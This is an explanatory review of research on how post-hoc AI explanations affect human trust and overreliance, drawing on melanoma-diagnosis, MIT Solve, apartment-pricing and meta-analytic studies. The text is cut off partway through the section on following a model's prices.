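# Overtrust in AI systems caused by post-hoc explanations

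## Post-hoc explanations, trust and overtrust

AI systems often give reasons for their answers. A bank's scoring program lists the factors that counted against an applicant, and a chatbot explains why its advice is sound. Such an account is called a post-hoc explanation when a separate method, or a further call to the model, produces it after the output, with no guarantee that it shows how the system reached that output. Overtrust is more trust in a system than its reliability warrants. Many experiments suggest that people who see a reason tend to trust the AI more and follow it more often, even when its answer is wrong. Researchers still disagree about how strong the link between explanations and overtrust is and what causes it.

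The running example here is a dermatologist looking at a magnified photograph of a mole. An AI system labels the mole as melanoma, the cancer that causes most skin-cancer deaths, and gives black dots at its edge as the reason, with an outline drawn around them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a similar system and tested it on 116 clinicians, who had to tell melanomas from nevi, the ordinary moles that resemble them.

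### Reading a model and explaining one

Some models need no separate explanation. If a program reports melanoma whenever it finds two or more warning signs from a fixed list, a doctor can read the rule, repeat the count and see exactly how the program reached its answer. Most image classifiers, however, are neural networks, which calculate an answer from the pixels using millions of learned numbers. Nobody can trace that calculation to a medical reason, so any explanation of such a "black box" has to come from a separate method.

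Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first imperfectly. If the imitation were perfect, the black box could be discarded. An explanation that matches the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Rudin prefers to use readable models from the start when the stakes are high, and points to a three-rule model that predicts re-arrest from only age and past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use, which has more than 130 inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "readable by design" is itself a claim that needs testing. Some researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers by which a language model gives some words more influence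 than others, as a built-in explanation, until later work cast doubt on this.

The melanoma system falls somewhere in between. It reports melanoma if it detects at least two characteristics on a list compiled for it from established diagnostic criteria, a rule that a doctor can read. But a neural network detects each characteristic, and a heat-map method supplies the outlines. The system's explanations are therefore probably closer to how it actually works than most explanations people encounter, so its results may not apply to post-hoc explanations in general.

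### The main kinds

Feature attributions give each part of the input a score for how much it pushed the output one way or the other. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. To explain the label on the mole, LIME divides the photograph into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of melanoma each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, in which copies close to the original count for more. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises

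$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the photograph, $\pi_x$ a measure of closeness to $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ the complexity of $g$. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards brevity, so the user gets a compromise, and one that holds only for inputs near this mole. SHAP, the other common method, borrows the Shapley value from game theory: a feature's score is the average change it makes to the output when one adds it to every possible combination of the other features.

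Heat maps colour the regions of an image that most influenced the output. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reviews 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, 17 of which used image-based explanations, most often a heat-map method called Grad-CAM. A heat map shows which regions mattered but not why. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" and the map supporting "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Chanda and colleagues describe how this affects a doctor, who sees the map highlight the lower left of a mole, finds something suspicious there, and assumes that the system responded to the same thing.

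A system can also retrieve similar past cases, here photographs of earlier moles with known diagnoses, and leave the doctor to work out how they are similar. Other systems give written reasons. In one design that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, an extra component learns to write these reasons from examples of human explanations, but nothing ensures that its text reflects how the decision was made. With a language model, the user can ask why, and a further call to the model produces an answer.

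A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. It is not strictly post hoc, but users receive it as an explanation, and like post-hoc explanations it is not guaranteed to be accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, treats reasoning traces, highlighted words and written reasons as explanations whose accuracy researchers must test. Some users see only a summary of the trace, which can add its own inaccuracies about how the model reached its answer.

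### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the AI will be right or helpful. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) separates trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and notes that people often trust systems that are not trustworthy. Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects typical questions, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" In the melanoma experiment, clinicians rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 10.

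When people rate their trust in an AI system, they seem mostly to be rating how often they expect it to be right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 members of the British public rated a skin-lesion AI on 15 cases, using separate sliders for trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Trust correlated with trustworthiness at 0.93 and with estimated accuracy at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Overtrust can therefore be measured, in principle, as the amount by which the rating exceeds the system's actual accuracy. For example, a doctor who expects a system to be right 95 times in 100 overtrusts it if it is right only 80 times.

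Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the AI's answer or acting on it. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, as when a doctor cuts out a harmless mole because the AI called it a melanoma. If she overrules a correct melanoma warning, researchers call it disuse or under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. Visser and colleagues, for instance, use "overtrust" for what most others call overreliance.

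An explanation can change a user's trust in a system without changing what they do. Suppose a doctor has already decided that a mole is a melanoma, and the AI agrees. An explanation that mentions the same black dots she noticed may raise her trust score from 7 to 9, but she was going to remove the mole anyway. Her behaviour can also change without her trust changing, if she distrusts the system as much as before but follows its advice when she is tired at the end of a long clinic.

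Something like the first case appears in the melanoma data. Chanda and colleagues report that trust rose by 17.5% with explanations, while the share of diagnoses that matched the AI's rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. But the average trust score rose only from about 6.7 to just under 7 out of 10. The 17.5% figure appears to be an average of case-by-case percentage changes, which gives great weight to scores that start low. Agreement is also a loose measure of reliance, because a doctor who reaches the same diagnosis unaided counts as agreeing.

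### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness and plausibility are two different ways an explanation can be good. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the prediction, whether or not the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

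An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its output. For example, photographs of suspicious moles sometimes contain rulers or a surgeon's pen marks, and a classifier can pick up on those instead of the skin. If a text generator trained on dermatologists' reports explains the result, the doctor reads about black dots and irregular lines even though the classifier based its diagnosis on the ruler. The text would be just as fluent if the diagnosis were wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg think this sort of explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who has to decide whether someone will reoffend.

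The standard example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it, and the number who named snow or background as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations were useful because they were accurate and made a poor case for "wolf". The sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, but the result shows that an explanation can lower trust.

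Faithfulness is hard to check. Readers cannot judge it by eye, since a reader who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. For the melanoma system, they scrambled the pixels marked as important and measured how much the output changed. Such tests rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, their results can vary across tasks and models.

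### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on overtrust comes from variations on one experimental design. People judge a series of cases whose correct answers the experimenters know. They work alone, with only the AI's answer, or with the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI must be wrong on some cases, because otherwise following it is always correct and overreliance cannot appear.

In the melanoma experiment, the same clinicians completed all three conditions in turn. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and nevi equal weight, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's answer, and 73.2% with both the answer and explanations. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

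The effect of explanations should be measured against a prediction-only condition, in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation. Doctors who saw the AI's answer with an explanation were seven percentage points more accurate than unaided doctors, but nearly all of that gain came from the answer. Without this comparison, explanations can also look more dangerous than they are. Clinicians agreed with 67.9% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations and 63% when they did not. Explanations can account for at most the difference of 4.8 points, which was not significant. The study by Ventura and colleagues had no prediction-only condition. All 418 participants saw the heat map, so their ratings cannot show how it affected trust.

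What an experiment can show about explanations depends on which conditions it compares and in what order. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained an AI's output, with and without an accompanying text by a language model. Perceived trust was 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale with the text. Both conditions included the charts, so this is the effect of adding a second explanation to a first. A trust rating also does not show whether the text would have changed anyone's decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose the same 16 images twice, first with only the AI's answer and then with explanations. Accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%, but the second look may have helped by itself.

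Participants also see few AI errors. In the first experiment, the 116 clinicians each judged about 15 images with explanations, and the AI was right roughly four times in five, so each clinician saw perhaps three wrong answers. The plausible range for the change in agreement with wrong answers was therefore wide, from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have done no harm or a good deal of it. Overall accuracy can hide such a change, because extra agreement with right answers may cancel out extra agreement with wrong ones. Some researchers use measures from signal detection theory to separate better judgement from a greater readiness to agree with the AI.

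### Early hopes

Explanations first seemed promising because people liked them. In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl found that explaining film recommendations could make users more willing to accept them. Acceptance was a sensible goal in that setting, since a bad film recommendation does little harm.

Ribeiro and colleagues cited that finding and went further, arguing that explanations would help people decide when to trust a single prediction and whether to trust a model at all. One of their tests used two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first scored 94% on the usual test data by relying on accidental features, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, but only 57.3% on fresh web pages. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The usual test favored the first classifier, but crowd workers with no training in machine learning mostly chose the second after comparing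 explanations. The original case for LIME therefore included catching bad models. Visser and colleagues observe that much of the later work kept the idea that explaining a system raises trust in it, and paid less attention to cases where trust should fall.

Lawmakers have also called for explanations. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A recital of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 mentions a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but recitals are not binding, and lawyers dispute whether the binding articles contain such a right. Chanda and colleagues write as if they do. The EU's AI Act goes further and, for certain high-risk systems, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The American rule comes closest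 to requiring faithfulness, because the lender must name the factors that actually led to the refusal, and even a clear explanation can misstate them.

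## The view that explanations raise trust whether or not the AI is right

Some researchers think that explanations mostly make people more likely to agree with an AI. On this view, a convincing explanation has much the same effect whether the AI is right or wrong, because people seldom have another way to tell. Lawmakers who require explanations, like the researchers who introduced LIME, hoped instead that explanations would help people spot bad decisions.

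On this view, explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless, but the AI labels it a melanoma and outlines black dots at its edge to explain why. If the outline makes her more likely to change her mind, it may save a patient's life when the AI is right and lead to a needless operation when it is wrong. The view has to include wrong answers, because explanations that raised acceptance of right answers only would be working as their designers intended.

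A study can support one claim without supporting the other, and trust ratings on their own support neither.

### Right and wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference for this view, starts from a weakness in earlier studies. Several had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was nearly always much better at the task than the people were. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the gap is that wide, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. To find out whether explanations help people judge an AI's answers, Bansal and colleagues needed an AI about as accurate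 as its users.

They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks and, after screening, kept about 100 in each condition. In two of the tasks, people read 50 reviews of beers or books and decided whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered 20 four-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. In pilot tests, people working without the AI had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law questions.

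The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its percentage confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words that LIME had identified as contributing most to the answer. No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the law questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants therefore read a competent argument for it. After each review, they learned whether they had judged it correctly. They could also earn a bonus, but not by simply copying the AI.

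Explanations made almost no difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that answer. Accuracy stayed flat because people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better than people who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, but did worse when it was wrong, on both the beer reviews and the law questions. A beer review has only two possible labels, so doing worse when the AI is wrong means accepting its wrong answer more often. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a gain of one percentage point on the reviews it got right would offset a loss of five points on the ones it got wrong.

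This is evidence for both claims, although the evidence about wrong answers is weaker. Bansal and colleagues show the split in a chart, but their text gives neither the acceptance rates nor a significance test for it. The AI also made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the law questions. However, an earlier pilot on the beer reviews, with a simpler classifier and 50 workers in each condition, showed the same pattern.

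The book reviews are an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task, and that participants who had seen it make mistakes began to ignore it. About 30% of the people whose comments they analysed for this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the law questions. If they are right, explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers mainly where the errors are hard to see, which is also where users most need help.

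The AI in these experiments was a text classifier that predates current chatbots, but more recent work has found a similar pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested ordinary-language explanations alongside advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the view that explanations raise trust when the AI is right, but doesn't settle whether they also do so when it is wrong.

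Only the change on right answers was significant, but the paper warns against concluding from this that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. That conclusion would require evidence that explanations affected right advice differently from wrong advice, and the experiment found no significant difference. A small increase in agreement in every case would produce much the same numbers. The melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues likewise found a rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses that was too uncertain to count as evidence by itself.

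### Reasons to reject

The reviews and law questions were artificial tasks with known answers. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people made real choices with a language model's help. The experiment was done with MIT Solve, a program that runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals entered in a 2024 competition on health equity. They made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal was good enough for the next round.

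Evaluators judged proposals under one of three conditions at a time: alone, with a pass-or-reject recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with that recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. GPT-4 is now an old model, but it is still common for a language model to give a verdict and then a fluent paragraph supporting it.

Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues separated the effect of the narratives from that of the bare recommendations. The narratives made no significant difference on objective screening criteria, which an evaluator could settle from facts. But when GPT-4 failed a proposal on subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if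 they had a narrative to read.

The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions. According to the 2025 paper, evaluators made better decisions with either kind of AI help than alone, but narratives were no more helpful than bare recommendations. In the latest version of the research, however, the conclusion is that bare recommendations improve the quality of decisions "whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*).

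This happens partly because GPT-4 produces both the recommendation and the rationale by predicting text, and it can write a coherent case for a bad verdict about as easily as for a good one. An evaluator who reads the rationale therefore gets a persuasive argument but learns little about whether to overrule the verdict. The 2025 paper attributes the extra agreement to how persuasive the narratives were and how consistent they were across criteria. Wright reports that the newer version describes a loss of "productive overrides", cases where a person correctly overrules a bad recommendation. According to that version, evaluators read the narrative instead of checking the proposal themselves.

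The main harm was that evaluators wrongly rejected good proposals. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newer version, the researchers blame negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A rejection is also easier to defend, since it commits nobody to spending money or time on an idea that may fail. The narrative gives evaluators an argument for a decision they were already inclined to make. As a result, they let fewer weak proposals through but turned away substantially more of the strong ones. This is a bad trade at the first stage of a competition, because later judges can still catch a weak proposal, whereas a rejected one is not reviewed again. The 2025 paper also cautiously reports some evidence that the rejected proposals included unconventional ideas with high potential.

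The experiment supports both claims, but mainly for recommendations to reject. Averaged over all recommendations, the narratives seem to have had little effect. Okoone reports that evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendation agreed with it roughly 75% of the time, with or without a narrative, compared with 54% for evaluators who didn't see it and agreed only by coincidence. Most of the rise in agreement therefore came from the recommendation itself.

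The experiment's standard for a wrong answer is also less definite than a test's marking key. A recommendation counted as wrong if it disagreed with a panel of four human experts, who can be mistaken about which young ventures deserve a chance. One result from the earlier paper favors narratives. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its recommendations overruled it more often, particularly if they had a narrative. The text may have given them something specific to check and dispute, or evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked around for reasons to overrule it.

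### Trust and responsibility

An explanation could lead people into error by replacing their own checking, but also through trust in the AI's competence or a feeling that the AI is responsible for the outcome. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied the last two in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People made a first judgement, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. About half also saw a SHAP-based explanation of how features of the car had affected the AI's answer.

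The main measure was the number of "negative consultations", in which someone starts with the right answer but switches to the AI's wrong one. This measure is stricter than agreement with the AI. In a positive consultation, someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its input data so that it was right on only half of the cars, no better than chance. Participants got no feedback on their answers. On average, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and more than half never did.

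After the twelve cars, participants rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent it was, and how far it was responsible for the decisions. People who had seen explanations found the AI more transparent. Transparency, in turn, was linked to negative consultations in two conflicting ways. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these errors, as one would hope if they understood its reasoning. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible, and both of these went with more errors. The statistical model adds up the links as follows:

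$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.796 \times 0.265}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.664 \times 0.327}_{\text{through responsibility}} \approx 0.173$$

In each product, the first number is the strength of the link from transparency to trust or responsibility, and the second is the strength of the link from that factor to errors. The total is positive, so people who found the AI more transparent gave up right answers more often overall. Matschak and colleagues compare the role of responsibility to social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort when others share the work. Someone who feels that a decision partly belongs to the AI has less reason to check it.

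They also call it a paradox that neither trust nor responsibility had a significant link to positive consultations, since explanations then seem to lead people into errors without helping them correct any. The overall links are less paradoxical, because transparency's link to positive consultations was 0.174, almost identical to its link to negative ones. People who found the AI transparent were more inclined to switch to its answer whether it was right or wrong, as holders of the view would expect.

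All these figures start from how transparent the AI felt to participants, which weakens them because the researchers controlled only who saw an explanation. Seeing one had a modest effect on that feeling (0.192). Multiplying this by the total of 0.173 gives an effect of about 0.03 on negative consultations, which is close to zero. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making these errors was 0.105, small enough to be chance among 200 people. The order of events is also uncertain because participants gave their ratings at the end, and someone who had followed the AI several times may have called it competent to justify doing so.

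The direct link between perceived transparency and fewer errors is also fragile. It appears only when the statistical model controls for trust, and the ratings of transparency and trust were so closely related (a correlation of 0.774) that their effects are difficult to separate. Without that control, higher perceived transparency was associated with slightly more errors. The study is therefore more useful as an account of how explanations might cause overreliance than as evidence that they do.

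There is more direct evidence that people read explanations instead of checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to record where people looked while they considered an AI's advice on nurses' shifts. When an explanation was on the screen, they gave more of their attention to it and less to the shift plan they were supposed to be deciding on. Yet they accepted no more of the advice than they did without explanations. Less checking apparently doesn't always lead to more agreement, at least when the explanation isn't persuasive enough to change anyone's mind. The paper attributes the lack of effect to explanations that were not noticeable or concise enough.

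### Trust without a change in behaviour

Some of the evidence for this view is only about attitudes. A 2025 study tested explanations for Bayesian optimisation, a technique in which software suggests which settings to try next when each trial is slow or expensive. Every format of explanation raised users' trust on a questionnaire. This supports the claim that explanations make people feel more trust, but it does not show that users accepted more of the software's suggestions.

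Other studies also found that people's attitudes to explanations did not match their behaviour. In one condition, Bansal and colleagues replaced LIME's highlights with phrases that a researcher had picked by hand. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were no more accurate. Participants in the nurse-scheduling study also welcomed the explanations, and several said that explanations made them trust the advice more and feel more willing to act on it. However, neither their scores on a trust questionnaire nor the number of suggestions they accepted changed significantly.

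A designer who relied on users' comments would have concluded in both cases that the explanations were a success.

### Explanations as a safeguard

People who hold this view conclude that explanations are a poor safeguard against an AI's mistakes and may weaken a better one, the human reviewer. Many rules for risky uses of AI rely on a reviewer to stop the system when it goes wrong. Bansal and colleagues worry that explanations may merely reassure a reviewer such as a doctor, who then approves more of what the computer proposes. She would still sign every decision, but her signature would be weaker evidence to a patient that the decision was right, because she would also have signed more of the wrong ones.

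One reply is that people often trust AI too little, so a push towards agreement might help them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence of this undertrust in *Beyond AI advice*, which reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including the beer and book reviews and the melanoma experiment. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

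Useful contradictions were also more common than harmful ones (21% of all cases versus 13%). Suppose an explanation made people ten percentage points more likely to switch in both situations. Per 100 decisions, people would correct about 2.1 more of their own errors and adopt about 1.3 more of the AI's. Their accuracy would rise slightly, although they would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

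Under this view, explanations can still improve decisions overall, because agreeing more often with a fairly accurate AI can help even if people do it indiscriminately. People who hold this view object to treating explanations as protection against the AI's errors. The reviewer is there to catch those errors, and if explanations do raise trust in wrong answers, they make her worse at catching them.

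There is less agreement about what to do. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) draws on the MIT Solve results and recommends leaving out rationales when people screen ideas. It also suggests having the AI write the strongest possible case for each idea before anyone scores it, to offset the bias towards rejection. Wright notes that the MIT Solve researchers stop short of telling organizations to remove explanations. According to Okoone, they think written reasons could be useful in work such as fraud detection, where an organization may want a bias towards rejecting suspicious cases.

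Matschak and colleagues would keep explanations but have people record their own judgement before seeing one. They also want systems to warn users that an explanation is only an approximation. They argue that regulators who demand more explanation may not get better decisions if the explanations lead people to rely too much on the AI.

Berger and colleagues propose keeping the person's judgement entirely separate from the AI's. In their scheme, a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, makes the decision. In simulations based on the existing data, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. But on the cases that the AI got wrong, the scheme was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who saw the AI's advice, because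 the second person often made the same mistake as the AI.

The MIT Solve researchers suggest testing another approach, which is to show reasons on both sides. Bansal and colleagues had already tried a version in which the explanation also gave the case for the AI's second choice when the AI's confidence was low. People became less inclined to agree with the AI on those items, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The second argument may have made them doubt the AI's answer, but they still had to find the right one themselves.

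## The view that the effect is small or uneven

Other researchers think that explanations change people's trust and behaviour only slightly on average, and that the change depends heavily on the task and on how the explanation is presented. Sometimes explanations have no measurable effect, and occasionally people trust a system less after reading one. The main evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one average, and from large experiments that found no effect.

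### The average across studies of trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results, and it is weak by the scale they use.

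A correlation of that size can still matter. In an experiment where half the participants saw explanations, it would mean that the two groups' average trust differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose doctors rate their trust in an AI from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of two points. Those who saw explanations would then rate it about 0.8 points higher on average. If you picked one doctor at random from each group, the one who had seen explanations would have the higher rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

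The results also varied widely between studies. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of this variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation in most settings is between zero and just under 0.4. This is good evidence that the relationship is uneven, but gives little reason to think that explanations often lower trust.

These studies probably don't belong in a single average, though. Only 30 of the 90 used methods such as LIME and SHAP, while 25 used readable models, which need no post-hoc explanation. Another 17 focused on data governance and ethics. Atf and Lewis also say that 30 of the studies measured trust through interviews and observation, and it isn't clear how they got a correlation from those. An average over such different studies doesn't estimate the effect of any particular kind of explanation.

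The average also cannot show that explanations cause trust. Atf and Lewis selected studies partly on whether they reported statistics such as composite reliability, which researchers use to check multi-question survey scales, so many of the studies were probably surveys. In a survey, people who already like a system may rate it as both easy to understand and trustworthy, even if its explanations had no effect on their opinion. In the used-car experiment by Matschak and colleagues, for instance, perceived transparency and trust were very closely related, but seeing an explanation had only a modest effect on perceived transparency. The average could therefore overstate the effect of explanations on trust.

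### Clinicians' trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles for studies of how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust, and found only ten. Five reported that explanations raised trust and three found no effect. The other two found that explanations could raise trust or lower it, for instance when they were complex or contradictory. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged that all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how researchers ran or reported them could have distorted the results.

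A count like this gives a study of two physicians the same weight as a study of 295. One of the three studies that found no effect involved only two physicians. Another looked at whether 13 radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy, which reveals little about explanations. In the third, more informative study, 223 physicians read X-rays with and without annotations marking the important areas, and the annotations had little or no effect on their trust in the AI.

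Some of the positive results have a different weakness because they rest on clinicians' own opinions about explanations. In one study, 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust. People can misjudge what changed their minds, and a question like that encourages them to agree. The largest study, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, found another correlation between two opinions: physicians who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it.

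One of the two mixed studies fits the view that explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. In that study, 41 physicians and pharmacists reviewing chemotherapy prescriptions were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot the incorrect ones.

The review found little good evidence on clinicians as of March 2023, when its search ended, so it doesn't show that the effect on them is small.

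### Better decisions

The evidence is stronger on whether explanations help people make correct decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study compared how often separate groups of people chose the right answer.

Haag found that people who had an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect, across 4,589 participants. They did better than people who had only the AI's answer by 0.09 standard deviations, across 7,706 participants. If scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the advantage is about five points over no help and less than one point over the answer alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer, as it did in the first melanoma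 experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

Even this small advantage may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants being removed after the experiment began. The average benefit of explanations over the AI's answer alone was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. The high-risk figure is uncertain because it comes from only four studies, but without them the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

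Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues reached a similar average with far less data in an earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They found nine suitable articles, and their comparison between explained and unexplained AI answers covered just 999 observations. It showed a benefit of 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. They estimated that the true effect in a new study might be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, a range that includes both serious harm and a large benefit.

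The effect looks less uneven in Haag's larger collection of studies. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. Haag also found no significant difference between the main types of explanation. So for accuracy, there is better evidence that the effect is small than that it is uneven.

However, these figures measure accuracy, and people can trust an AI more without making better decisions. The meta-analysis also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, so it doesn't cover either melanoma experiment.

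### Following a model's prices

Some experiments measured directly how closely people followed an AI. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a pricing model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. Some people also saw the model's formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for every bathroom. For others, the model was a black box. The formula used either two features of the apartment or all eight.

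The formula was the model itself, so it was perfectly faithful, and this was not a test of post-hoc explanations. But if giving people reasons generally made them follow an AI more closely, they should have done so here too.

For ordinary apartments, people in the first experiment who saw the simple two-feature formula stayed no closer to the model's predicted prices than people who had the eight-feature black box. The experiment had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so this result is more informative than a null result from a small study. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Following the model more closely would have helped people, since its predictions were more accurate than their own estimates.

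In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but followed them no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate every price by themselves before they saw the model. This let the researchers measure how far the model changed each person's mind, using a quantity called weight of advice:

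$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

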